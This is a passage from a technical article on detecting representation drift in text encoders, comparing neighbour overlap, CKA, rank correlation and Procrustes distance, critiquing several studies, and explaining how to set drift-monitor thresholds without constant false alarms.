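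The alternative is to align the two sets of vectors first. The usual method, orthogonal Procrustes, finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings the old vectors *X* as close as possible to the new vectors *Y*:

$$\min_{Q}\;\lVert QX-Y\rVert\qquad\text{with } Q \text{ orthogonal}$$

The engineers could then compute paired distances as usual. But Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, object that alignment conflicts with the goal of detecting change, because it moves every item as close as possible to its old position, including the items that have changed. It may therefore hide some real changes and, in doing so, move unchanged items away from their old positions.

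The problem is worse with few texts and many dimensions. If 200 vectors in 768 dimensions are all perpendicular to each other, some rotation will map them exactly onto any other 200 mutually perpendicular vectors, in any order. The vectors for real prompts aren't all perpendicular, but an alignment based on 200 of them could still make two versions of the model look more alike than they are.

### Words that changed their neighbours

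Linguists developed these measures to find words whose meaning had changed. They trained one set of word vectors on texts from one period and another on texts from a later period, so the words served the same purpose as the shop's fixed prompts.

Hamilton and colleagues compared second-order similarity with ordinary cosine distance in six historical datasets. Four came from Google's collection of digitised books (English, English fiction, French and German, from 1800 to 1990). The other two were versions of a smaller American English collection, from which they examined the decades from 1850 to 2000. They measured how much each word changed from one decade to the next, using 25 neighbours, and reported consistent results with 10 to 50.

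No list of correct answers exists for thousands of words, so the study used parts of speech as a stand-in. Earlier research suggests that nouns often change because of culture and technology, while verbs more often change through gradual processes within the language. In all six datasets, the neighbour measure gave nouns higher rates of change, relative to verbs, than cosine distance did. Cosine distance tended to show more change in verbs, though French nouns had high rates on both measures.

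They also examined six words with well-known histories. The neighbour measure showed more change in "gay", "virus" and "cell", which gained new meanings from culture and technology, while cosine distance showed more change in "actually", "must" and "promise", which changed more gradually. The researchers chose these six words themselves, and the noun-verb comparison depends on its underlying assumption. Still, the study provides good evidence that the two measures respond to different changes, so if one rises while the other stays flat, neither is necessarily broken.

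Gonen and colleagues replaced cosine distance with a count of how many of a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours were the same in both collections. They compared this count with cosine distance after Procrustes alignment, using nine pairs of collections, including tweets by younger and older celebrities, weekday and weekend tweets, French and Hebrew tweets from 2014 and 2018, and English books from 1900 and 1990.

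The neighbours made the results easy to interpret. Among younger celebrities, "dam" had neighbours such as "damm" and "mannnn", and among older ones "river" and "reservoir". The method was also more stable: when the team retrained the word vectors with a different random seed, its list of most-changed words varied less than the list from aligned cosine distance in every comparison. *A Greek Parliament Proceedings Dataset for Computational Linguistics and Political Analysis* (2022) repeated this kind of test with ten training runs on parliamentary speeches and again found the neighbour method the most stable of those compared.

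Stability isn't accuracy, since a method that always returned the same wrong list would be perfectly stable. When Gonen and colleagues compared both methods with human ratings of German words, the results were mixed:

| Test set | Words used | Neighbour method | Aligned cosine distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Differences between subject areas (SURel) | 21 | 0.859 | 0.800 |
| Changes over time (DURel) | 19 | 0.590 | 0.814 |

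The figures are rank correlations with the ratings. The methods scored about the same on a second measure, which also depends on where the words rank in the whole vocabulary. There were too few words for either result to be decisive.

Alignment may be better when there is little text. *Dynamics of Meaning* (Jayatilleke and de Silva, 2026) studied Sinhala from the 13th to the 20th century using only about 65,000 words of dated text, and found that Procrustes alignment tracked neighbourhoods more stably than a method without alignment. That method used each word's distances to 261 reference words, not its nearest neighbours, so the study doesn't directly contradict Gonen and colleagues, who warn that their method needs a fairly large collection. The shop's engineers don't train their encoder on 200 prompts, so this shortage of text doesn't affect them.

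### What fine-tuning did to old facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied why a language model that learns new facts starts to get old ones wrong. They used paired cosine distance and what they call a neighbourhood measure in the same experiment.

The researchers first asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, thousands of factual questions to find out which answers it knew. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

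The team tested two remedies. The first was to train only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The second, self-distillation, freezes a copy of the model after training on known facts for one epoch (one pass through the data). Later training penalises the model if its next-token probabilities move away from the copy's.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out old facts |
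|---|---:|---:|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | n/a | 95.8% |

Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern, with 11 to 12 points of forgetting under standard fine-tuning.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the small model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning 10,000 new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 with the identifiers. Replacing one or two pieces of the realistic names with random ones reduced the drop to 7.2 and 3.8 points. With a million facts, accuracy fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the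 identifiers. The forgetting therefore depended much more on how closely the new names resembled real ones than on how many facts the model learned.

In the runs with 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues recorded the activation in layer 14 of 28 at the last token of each held-out place name, and computed its cosine distance from the activation before fine-tuning (the paired distance from earlier). This distance rose to about 0.05 within the first epoch in every condition, which they attribute to the model learning the question format. It stayed there with self-distillation and with random identifiers, but rose further to about 0.11 with realistic names and standard fine-tuning. They write these distances as 5% and 11%, but they are not proportions. They correspond to angles of about 18 and 27 degrees.

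### Did the neighbourhoods reorganise?

The second measure, called neighbourhood structure, is the average change in cosine over all pairs in a random sample *S* of the held-out places:

$$\mathrm{NS}=\frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{x,x'\in S}\Big|\cos\big(\mathbf h_t(x),\mathbf h_t(x')\big)-\cos\big(\mathbf h_0(x),\mathbf h_0(x')\big)\Big|$$

Here **h**₀ is the activation before fine-tuning and **h**ₜ is the activation at a later point *t*. Despite its name, the measure doesn't use nearest neighbours. It has no *k* and weights distant and close pairs equally. In a sample of 1,000 places, only about 1% of the terms would pair a place with one of its ten nearest neighbours.

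The nearest-neighbour measure reached about 0.07 with standard fine-tuning and 0.02 with self-distillation. Because both this measure and the paired distance were high under standard fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the old representations had reorganised rather than just moved as a block. They regard this as a sign of localised interference.

The figures don't establish this, because a block movement can produce them. Suppose the held-out places start as vectors of length 1 with a mean cosine of 0.66, and fine-tuning adds the same vector to all of them, at right angles to each, with a squared length of 0.26. Every place then has a cosine of 1/√1.26 = 0.89 with its old self, so the paired distance is 0.11. A cosine of *c* between two places becomes

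$$c'=\frac{c+0.26}{1.26}$$

which is an average increase of 0.26 × 0.34/1.26 = 0.07. Both numbers match the reported ones. But a larger *c* always gives a larger *c*′, so every place keeps exactly the same neighbours in the same order. Nothing has reorganised.

The team also measured the average cosine between the held-out places and the invented ones, which fell by about 0.09. This also fits a block movement. If the invented places started with a mean cosine of 0.66 to the real ones and did not move, the average would fall by 0.07. If they moved equally far in a different direction, it would fall by 0.14.

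The example assumes a starting cosine of 0.66 to make the arithmetic match, so it shows only that a block movement is possible. The self-distillation figures fit less well. A common shift that gave a paired distance of 0.05 would change the cosines by 0.03, but they changed by 0.02, so some of the movement must have been of another kind, such as a rotation.

Real reorganisation could produce the same figures. The experiment with four kinds of names is also still good evidence that similar names interfere with each other. A direct test of the claim would be to measure how much the held-out places' nearest neighbours before fine-tuning overlap with those after it. The overlap would stay at 1 after a common shift and fall if the places had changed neighbours.

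### Changes that keep every neighbour

Neighbour overlap does not detect a common shift, even a harmful one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that any change that keeps the distances in the same order leaves every neighbour list the same. Suppose the shop's software answers a message automatically if its cosine with a stored question is at least 0.8, and otherwise passes it to a person. An update that halves every cosine distance turns a cosine of 0.6 into 0.8. The software will now answer many messages that it used to pass on, but the overlap is still 1.

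Overlap also misses clusters that move closer together or further apart while keeping their internal order. If each refund prompt's ten nearest neighbours are all refund prompts, the lists don't show where the delivery prompts are. Second-order similarity misses this too, because it uses only the prompts on those lists. Gonen and colleagues consider this an advantage in their work, where names tend to move as a group without any change in how people use them.

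The next table compares three measures on 100 refund prompts and 100 delivery prompts, with *k* = 10. Before the update, the cosine between two prompts is 0.94 to 0.96 if they share a topic and 0.49 to 0.51 if they don't. The last column shows the measure from Kaplan and colleagues.

| Change | Paired distance | Neighbour overlap | Average change in cosine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All vectors rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 |
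| The two topics exchange places as groups | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| All vectors gain the same component (squared length 0.26) | 0.11 | 1 | 0.06 |
| The topics move from 60 to 90 degrees apart | 0.03 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Prompts change places at random within their topic | 0.05 | 0.10 | under 0.02 |

Only the nearest-neighbour overlap clearly detects the last change. This change would matter to a shop that shows customers the three closest help articles, because most customers would now see different ones. The other rows are reasons to also record the paired distance and the average change in cosine.

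### How many neighbours?

If *k* is small, near-ties can easily change the overlap. Increasing *k* too far makes the overlap less sensitive to real changes, until at *k* = *n* − 1 each list contains all the other prompts and the overlap is always 1. Gonen and colleagues found their method substantially more stable than aligned cosine distance in every comparison once *k* reached about 250, but they had vocabularies of tens of thousands of words. The shop can't use a *k* that large because it has only 200 prompts.

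The size of *k* relative to *n* matters more than *k* itself. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compares image models with language models on increasingly large collections. Shi and colleagues report its finding that overlap collapses if *k* stays fixed while the collection grows. They attribute at least part of the collapse to the ten nearest items being closer to the text in a larger collection, which makes the overlap depend on finer differences. When they kept *k* at a fixed share of the collection in their own tests, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

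If the shop expands its set from 200 prompts to 2,000 and keeps *k* = 10, the overlap may therefore fall even for the same two encoder versions. The engineers can raise *k* to 100 or recompute the old result on the new set. *Back into Plato's Cave* also uses a variant that scores the same texts throughout and adds new ones only as possible neighbours, so a change in the score can't come from averaging over different texts.

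Engineers can also report results for several values of *k*, as *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) does for 5,000 nouns in eight language models. If the overlap is low at *k* = 3 and high at *k* = 30, the update has mostly reordered close neighbours. If *k* is larger than the number of prompts in a topic, the lists include prompts from other topics, so they can show that refunds are now closer to gift cards than to deliveries.

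### Choosing the fixed texts

Duplicate prompts distort the overlap. Suppose 30 of the fixed prompts are "Where is my order?" and *k* = 10. All 30 have the same vector, so each has 29 equally close neighbours. If the software breaks ties by position in the file, it picks the same ten before and after the update, and these prompts have an overlap of 1 even if the update moved them next to a different topic. If it breaks ties at random, the expected overlap is 10/29, or 0.34, even if nothing changed. Random tie-breaking was the right choice for comparing March messages with this week's, but here it creates false drift. The engineers should keep only one copy of each prompt.

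Near-duplicates such as "Where's my order?" and "Where is my order please?" cause a milder version of the problem, because tiny numerical differences can change how they rank as neighbours. Removing most of them helps, and second-order similarity is less sensitive to those that remain.

The set has to cover the topics that matter. It also has to stay the same, because adding or removing a prompt can change the neighbours of all the others. The results from Kaplan and colleagues also suggest including texts that resemble the new training material. If the shop fine-tunes a model on a new range of garden furniture, existing products with similar names are most at risk. A set of only refund questions could show almost no change while the model starts to confuse one bench with another.

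## What is gained by comparing the whole table of pairwise distances?

Neighbour overlap uses only each prompt's few nearest neighbours. The shop's engineers can instead record the distances between all 19,900 pairs of their 200 fixed prompts in the old and new versions of the encoder, then compare the two tables. Like neighbour overlap, this does not require the two versions to share coordinates, but it also covers distant pairs.

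### Four prompts, two tables

Suppose the set has only four prompts. A and B are about refunds, C and D about deliveries. A and C are angry, B and D polite. In the old version, the first entry of each vector depends on the topic and the second on the tone: A is (0.8, 0.6), B is (0.8, −0.6), C is (−0.8, 0.6) and D is (−0.8, −0.6). An update makes tone count for more than topic, so A becomes (0.6, 0.8), B becomes (0.6, −0.8), and C and D change in the same way. Each vector turns by only 16 degrees, and the paired distance is 0.04. The cosine distances within each version are:

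| Pairs | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same topic, different tone (A–B and C–D) | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Same tone, different topic (A–C and B–D) | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Different topic and tone (A–D and B–C) | 2 | 2 |

Each prompt's nearest neighbour used to be the other prompt on its topic and is now the other prompt in its tone.

Such a table is called a distance matrix. To compare two of them, the engineers can rank the distances in each table and correlate the ranks. Tied pairs share a rank, so the old ranks for the three rows are 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, and the new ones are 3.5, 1.5 and 5.5. Subtracting the average rank of 3.5 gives −2, 0 and 2 for the old ranks and 0, −2 and 2 for the new ones. Each row covers two pairs, so the products of old and new values add up to 8, and the squares add up to 16 in each version. The correlation is therefore 8/16 = 0.5, and the drift score, which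 is one minus the correlation, is also 0.5. Neuroscientists use the same method, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brain areas and species.

### CKA and Procrustes distance

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares tables of dot products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. The engineers subtract each version's average vector from its vectors and compute the dot product of every pair, including each prompt with itself. If *K* is the old table and *L* the new one, then

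$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each table treated as one long vector. In the example, the averages are already zero. The numerator is 7.37 and the denominator is 8.63, so CKA is 0.85 and the drift score, one minus CKA, is 0.15.

With few texts and many dimensions, this formula makes versions look more similar than they are. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors with 768 entries each would have a CKA of about 0.79. The error is smaller for real embeddings because they vary in fewer directions, but the shop should still use the corrected ("debiased") version, as all three drift studies described below do.

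Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains between two sets of vectors after the Procrustes alignment from the previous section. The engineers first centre both sets and scale each so that its squared entries add up to 1. After the alignment, they add up the remaining squared differences and halve the total. No rotation brings the four prompts closer to their new positions, so the score is 0.04, the same as the paired distance. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that both versions must have the same number of dimensions, which the other two methods don't require.

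The same update therefore scores 0.5, 0.15 or 0.04, depending on the measure. A detector's sensitivity also depends on how much its score varies when nothing important has changed, so the larger number doesn't by itself make the rank correlation more sensitive.

### What each measure ignores

| Change to the vectors | Rank correlation of cosine distances | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
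| All rotate or reflect together | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| All double in length | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Some change in length but not direction | Ignores it | Responds | Responds |
| All gain the same added vector | May respond | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Distances change but keep their order | Ignores it | Usually responds | Usually responds |

A comparison that ignores rotations is useful when a provider retrains an encoder. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that if training only rotated a model's activations, CKA would stay near 1 no matter how far the paired cosine fell. This may partly explain why Si and Qin found that similarities between images stayed stable even though the images' activations had moved a long way.

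All three measures barely register one important change from the previous section, in which 100 refund prompts and 100 delivery prompts moved from 60 to 90 degrees apart. The rank score is 0 because the distances stay in the same order. The other two scores are about 0.01 or less because the topics still differ along one main direction and both measures adjust for overall size. The average change in cosine is 0.25, which shows the shift clearly.

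### Small directions and dimensional collapse

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary most. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a direction's influence on CKA grows with the square of its variance, while its influence on a measure closely related to Procrustes distance grows only in proportion to its variance.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and fifty others have 1 each. An update wipes out the fifty small ones, which removes a third of the total variance. CKA is still 0.998, while the Procrustes score is 0.18. Losing directions in this way is called dimensional collapse. Engineers can track it with the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry substantial variance:

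$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

Here λₖ is the variance along the *k*-th direction. The ratio is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten directions and 1 if it all lies along one. In this example it falls from 2.2 to 1. For the four prompts it is 1.9 both before and after the update, so it can't replace the other measures.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested this weakness on BERT. They deleted directions from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a simple classifier on what was left to judge whether film reviews were positive. They counted a deletion as detected once a measure put the original and reduced layers further apart than two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA detected the deletion only when 97% of the directions were gone and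 accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Procrustes distance detected it when about 85% were gone and accuracy was 70%.

A weighted form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which matches directions regardless of their size, needed only about 55%. But it also placed the seventh layer of one BERT model further from the seventh layer of an otherwise identical model trained with a different seed than from any other layer of its own model. A monitor using it would raise alarms over harmless retraining. CKA did best in this seed test, and Procrustes distance fell between CKA and weighted CCA.

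Kornblith and colleagues defend giving large directions more weight because these directions are similar across networks trained from different starting points. CKA is therefore a reasonable measure of whether two models are broadly alike, but it is less suitable for detecting small rearrangements. For instance, when the shop's prompts swap places at random within their topics, neighbour overlap falls to 0.10 and the rank score is about 0.25, but one minus CKA is below 0.01. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a variant of CKA that counts only pairs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both versions, which shifts the weight from broad layout to local detail.

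### The Geometric Canary

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) proposes using the rank correlation, which it calls Shesha, to monitor drift, and compares it with CKA and Procrustes distance. The first experiment covers 23 pairs of language models from 11 families, with 140 million to 7 billion parameters. Nearly every pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version tuned to follow instructions. Raju ran four sets of 50 prompts through each model, averaged the final layer's activations over each prompt, and scaled each resulting vector to length 1.

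The average drift was 25.1% by the rank measure and 12.9% by CKA. The gap was largest for factual statements, where the rank score was 2.37 times as high, and smallest for instructions, at 1.44 times. It also varied between models:

| Base model compared with its tuned version | Rank measure | CKA |
|---|---:|---:|
| BLOOM-1.1B | 10.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.5% | 6.5% |
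| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1% | 6.3% |

Raju interprets the rank measure's higher average as greater sensitivity, but the two percentages are on different scales, as in the example with four prompts. A fairer comparison would divide each measure's score by its score for a harmless change. One such change is storing the weights as 8-bit numbers, which barely affected accuracy in Raju's tests. An appendix table gives the average drift from this change as 2.1% by the rank measure and 1.4% by CKA. Instruction tuning scored about 12 times as high on the rank measure and 9 times as high on CKA, so the rank measure's advantage is much smaller. This comparison is still rough, because the two experiments used different sets of models and the main text gives 0.74% instead of 2.1%.

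The table shows that the measures respond to different things. The Qwen, Mistral and Llama pairs have almost the same CKA, but their rank scores range from 14% to 33%, so no conversion factor could turn one measure into the other.

CKA's preference for large directions, which Raju mentions, explains the first experiment better than Raju's other explanation, that CKA ignores rotations and Shesha doesn't. Rotations can't explain the result because the drift score compares cosine distances between whole vectors, which don't change when all the vectors rotate. Shesha is also the name of a score for a single model, which splits the vectors' entries into two halves, makes a distance matrix from each half, and correlates the two matrices. A rotation can change that score because it moves information between the halves.

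Some of the measured drift may not come from instruction tuning. Raju applied a chat template, the standard markers around a user's message, wherever a model had one. If only the tuned model had one, the two models received different text, and extra text alone moved activations in the padding experiment described earlier. Also, one of the 23 pairs contains no instruction-tuned model. It compares Pythia-1B with a version trained on text with duplicates removed, and the pair's rank score of 10.6% is slightly higher than BLOOM-1.1B's.

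The measured change also depends on the layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare four models with their fine-tuned versions layer by layer and found the largest changes in the later layers. Raju's final-layer scores may therefore overstate how much the models changed as a whole. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured Procrustes distance at seven depths instead of one, using 290 fixed inputs. *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026) used all three kinds of measure to compare 13 sets of vectors from a small Finnish model before and after further training.

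### Early warnings and false alarms

Raju next added random noise to 26 text encoders at 51 levels, from none to 0.5, and measured how well a simple classifier could still label the texts. According to the main text, the task was judging sentiment, but a table caption names a dataset for sentence similarity. Across the noise levels, the drift scores had nearly equal rank correlations with the loss of accuracy: 0.927 for the rank measure, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes distance. On 15 generative models, the correlations were 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903.

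With an alarm threshold of 5%, the rank measure gave a warning before CKA in 19 of the 26 encoders. The other seven were ties. On average, it reached the threshold at a noise level of 0.123, and CKA at 0.136. The averages from Raju's appendix show why:

| Noise level | Rank measure | CKA | Procrustes distance | Accuracy lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.10 | 5.4% | 3.9% | 15.4% | 0.4% |
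| 0.15 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 23.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.30 | 48.8% | 41.1% | 48.4% | 9.4% |
| 0.50 | 81.3% | 77.2% | 71.6% | 22.5% |

At moderate noise, CKA scores are always somewhat lower, so they reach any fixed threshold later. If the engineers set thresholds of 5.4% for the rank measure, 3.9% for CKA and 15.4% for Procrustes distance, each measure's average score would reach its threshold at a noise level of 0.10, and none would give an earlier warning than the others.

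The same problem affects the comparison of false alarms. Raju counts an alarm as false if accuracy has fallen by less than 1%. According to the text, Procrustes distance raised false alarms in 44% of such cases, and the rank measure and CKA each did so in 7.3%. A figure caption gives 38.7% for Procrustes distance and 6.5% for the rank measure. The text and caption may describe different sets of cases, because the caption's percentages match 48 and 8 of the 124 cases it mentions, while the text's would match 18 and 3 of 41. In both, the rate for Procrustes distance is six times the rate for the rank measure, and in the text the rank measure does no better than CKA.

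Much of that sixfold difference may come from how the Procrustes score is calculated. In an earlier paper, *Geometric Stability* (2026), Raju defines the score with a squared distance, as above. But when the noise doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the Procrustes score only doubles, as an unsquared distance would, while the other two scores more than quadruple. If the reported Procrustes scores are half the unsquared distance, the squared version at 0.10 would be about 4.7%, between CKA and the rank measure. All three would then cross 5% at nearly the same noise level.

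The results for the 23 model pairs also suggest that Raju used two formulas. Procrustes scores are lower than CKA scores for all 11 pairs with up to 1.1 billion parameters and higher for all 12 larger pairs. From Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-1.5B, for example, the Procrustes score rises from 2.9% to 22.3%, while the CKA score rises only from 4.9% to 5.0%. If the larger models' Procrustes scores are converted to the squared version, 11 of the 12 fit the same pattern as the smaller ones. Confirming this would require checking the code.

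Raju also compares the measures without a shared threshold. On small random changes to the weights, the AUC for detecting harm was 0.990 for the rank measure, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA. With the false alarm rate fixed at 5%, the rank measure detected 90.2% of the harmful changes and Procrustes distance detected 85.4%. These percentages would fit 37 and 35 out of 41, a difference of two cases. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer one measure over another once each has its own threshold.

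### Noise and real updates

The high correlations with accuracy are weak evidence about real updates. Adding more noise raises the drift scores and lowers accuracy, so almost any score that grows with the noise will correlate strongly with the drop in accuracy. When a provider fine-tunes a model, the vectors may move a long way because the model has improved.

*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) used CKA to compare further-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with the original. Larger differences went with lower loss during further training, but also with higher perplexity on other text, which means the models predicted that text less well. The correlations were only 0.38 and 0.35 in absolute value. An alarm based on the size of the change would not have distinguished improvement from degradation.

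### Changes that leave every answer the same

Like the cosines in Cain's experiments, these scores can change even when a model's outputs don't. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, tested this on three image classifiers, not language models. Armenta multiplied each neuron's activation by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusted the rest of the network to compensate, so the classifiers computed the same function as before, apart from rounding. Armenta made 50 such copies of each network and compared their activations with the original's on 25,000 photographs.

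CKA averaged between 0.90 and 0.94 for the three networks, and the rank correlation of distances averaged between 0.84 and 0.96. The distance left after Procrustes alignment was 23% to 30% of its maximum. All eight measures with a usable result showed some change. The largest rank drift among the three networks was 16%, more than Raju found for seven of the 23 language-model pairs, although image and language models may not be directly comparable.

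Still, CKA rated the altered copies as much more similar than truly different networks. Two different architectures scored between 0.36 and 0.54, and a trained network scored at most 0.06 against an untrained one. The size of the effect also depends on the random factors, which Armenta chose by hand, and factors closer to 1 would have produced less drift. Ordinary fine-tuning may never produce this kind of rescaling.

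CCA would be unaffected by Armenta's rescaling, but the shop has too few prompts to use it. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by all invertible linear changes gives the same result for every representation with at least as many dimensions as texts. With 200 prompts and 768 dimensions, CCA would give almost any two encoders a perfect similarity score.

This problem affects activations inside a model. The final embeddings of the shop's encoder are its output, so a change in the distances between them can change search results.

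### Little movement, confident mistakes

A small change isn't always a good sign either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied image encoders that classify land use and other features in aerial and satellite photographs. They simulated clouds, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity and compared the activations for clean and damaged versions of the same images. This study doesn't cover language models either.

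Lehmann and colleagues combined CKA with two other measures. The average cosine between the clean and damaged versions of each image measures how far individual images have moved, and the participation ratio detects dimensional collapse. Using all three makes sense because each can miss a change that another detects.

Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images had an average CKA of about 0.82 between clean and damaged images, against 0.61 for encoders trained on ordinary photographs. But the satellite and aerial encoders lost at least as much accuracy and made high-confidence mistakes more often. About 14% of their test images moved further than the median and were misclassified with over 90% confidence, compared with 6% for the encoders trained on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that when damage barely changes a representation, nothing lowers the classifier's confidence.

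The paper presents this as a hypothesis, because the evidence is correlational and this part of the study used a single random seed. In all 15 combinations of damage and severity, higher CKA was correlated with a greater loss of calibration, meaning that the encoders' confidence matched their accuracy less well. The median correlation was 0.39, and six of the 15 were statistically significant. The groups also differed in architecture and size, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had a high CKA of 0.79 but made the fewest confident mistakes.

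## How is a monitor run over time without constant false alarms?

If the shop's engineers run a daily test with a 5% false alarm rate, they should expect about 18 false alarms a year when nothing has changed. If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. An hourly test would raise about 438 a year, and the engineers would soon stop reading them. So they need to limit false alarms over months, not just in a single comparison.

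The usual measure is the average run length, the expected number of tests until the first false alarm. For independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate, it is 20. To get an average run length of a year from daily tests, each test needs a false alarm rate of 1/365, or about 0.27%. Even then, the chance of a false alarm within the first year is 63%, because the waiting time varies a lot.

When windows overlap, false alarms come in clusters. If the monitor checks the last seven days every hour, for example, consecutive windows share 167 of their 168 hours. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, report that common approximations for setting thresholds can miss the intended run length (the expected time until a false alarm) by a wide margin. Their method sets thresholds by simulation and lets them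 vary over time, which keeps the false alarm rate the same at every step. A constant threshold can't do that when windows overlap, because a window nearly identical to one that just passed will usually pass too.

### Window size

A larger window averages out more of the chance variation. In the earlier example, chance alone produced a centroid distance of about 0.0017 with 200 messages and 0.00017 with 2,000. *Sequential change-point detection based on nearest neighbors* (Chen, 2016) simulated a neighbour-based monitor on vectors with 1,000 entries. With a window of 200 vectors, the monitor detected a shift of 2.2 about as often as it detected a shift of 4.5 with a window of 50.

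The drawback is that new messages take longer to fill a large window. If every customer changes topic on a Monday, only one-seventh of a seven-day window covers the new topics by that evening.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured such delays on four classifiers that score how harmful a prompt is. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different, mostly harmful collection. The monitor compared the latest scores with the first scores in the stream using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of the first scores but only 60% of the latest scores are below 0.2, the gap at that point is 0.3.

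The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200, and the smaller window raised slightly more false alarms. The delays are close because most of these changes were large enough to trigger an alarm before either window filled. The shop could use a daily window for large changes and a weekly one for small changes, with a stricter threshold on each to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

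### Fixed or moving reference

Suppose the average vector turns by 1 degree a week, always in the same direction. If the monitor compares each week with the one before, the distance is always 1 − cos 1°, or 0.00015. Chance alone produces a distance of about 0.00033 when both weeks have 2,000 messages, so the monitor will probably never raise a justified alarm. After 52 weeks, however, the vector has turned by 52 degrees, and its distance from the starting vector is 0.38.

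With March as a fixed reference, the distance reaches 0.0024 after four weeks, about 14 times the chance level for that comparison. A moving reference also gives the monitor only one opportunity to detect a sudden change, because by the following week both samples contain the new topic and the score drops back.

But a fixed reference goes out of date. Once the shop starts selling garden furniture, the monitor could raise an alarm every week, and the engineers wouldn't notice a further change. Leong uses a fixed reference in the main experiments but recommends a moving one for long deployments in which harmless drift builds up. Leong did not compare the two on gradual harmless drift. A sensible compromise is to update the working reference only after someone has read the new messages and judged the change harmless, and to keep the March average permanently as a second reference.

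The reference also needs to be large enough. In one of Leong's tests, the share of new prompts rose gradually to 30%. The KS monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with a reference of 100 scores and in all 10 with a reference of 500. The larger reference varied less by chance, which allowed a lower threshold (0.187 instead of 0.292).

### Thresholds from drift-free periods

To allow for repeated checks, engineers can run the monitor on many streams without drift, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold at a high percentile of these maxima. This also accounts for overlapping windows. Leong used the 97th percentile of 50 maxima.

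The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 test runs. Leong counts 694 of the runs (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, it raised an alarm before the change, on a paired stream without a change, or both. The table gives the average delay for the fastest and slowest of five kinds of change.

| Classifier | Shortest average delay (prompts) | Longest average delay (prompts) | False alarms |
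|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 24.8 | 34.6 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.9 | 93.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 27.6 | 85.6 | 8.0% |

The false alarm rates probably differ so much partly because, with only 50 streams, the two or three highest maxima practically determine the 97th percentile. The streams used to measure false alarms also came from the same pool of prompts as those used to set the threshold, so the rates could be higher on new traffic. A switch from harmless to mostly harmful prompts is a much bigger change than most operators will face, so delays in practice are likely to be longer.

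Saeed and colleagues simulated 200 drift-free streams for each detector and set its threshold so that at most 5% of the streams triggered an alarm. On new drift-free streams, the false-alarm rates for six detectors on two models ranged from 2% to 10%. The 12 rates average 5.2%, so the calibration was nearly right overall, but a single detector can still have twice the intended rate. Saeed and colleagues call their calibration somewhat optimistic.

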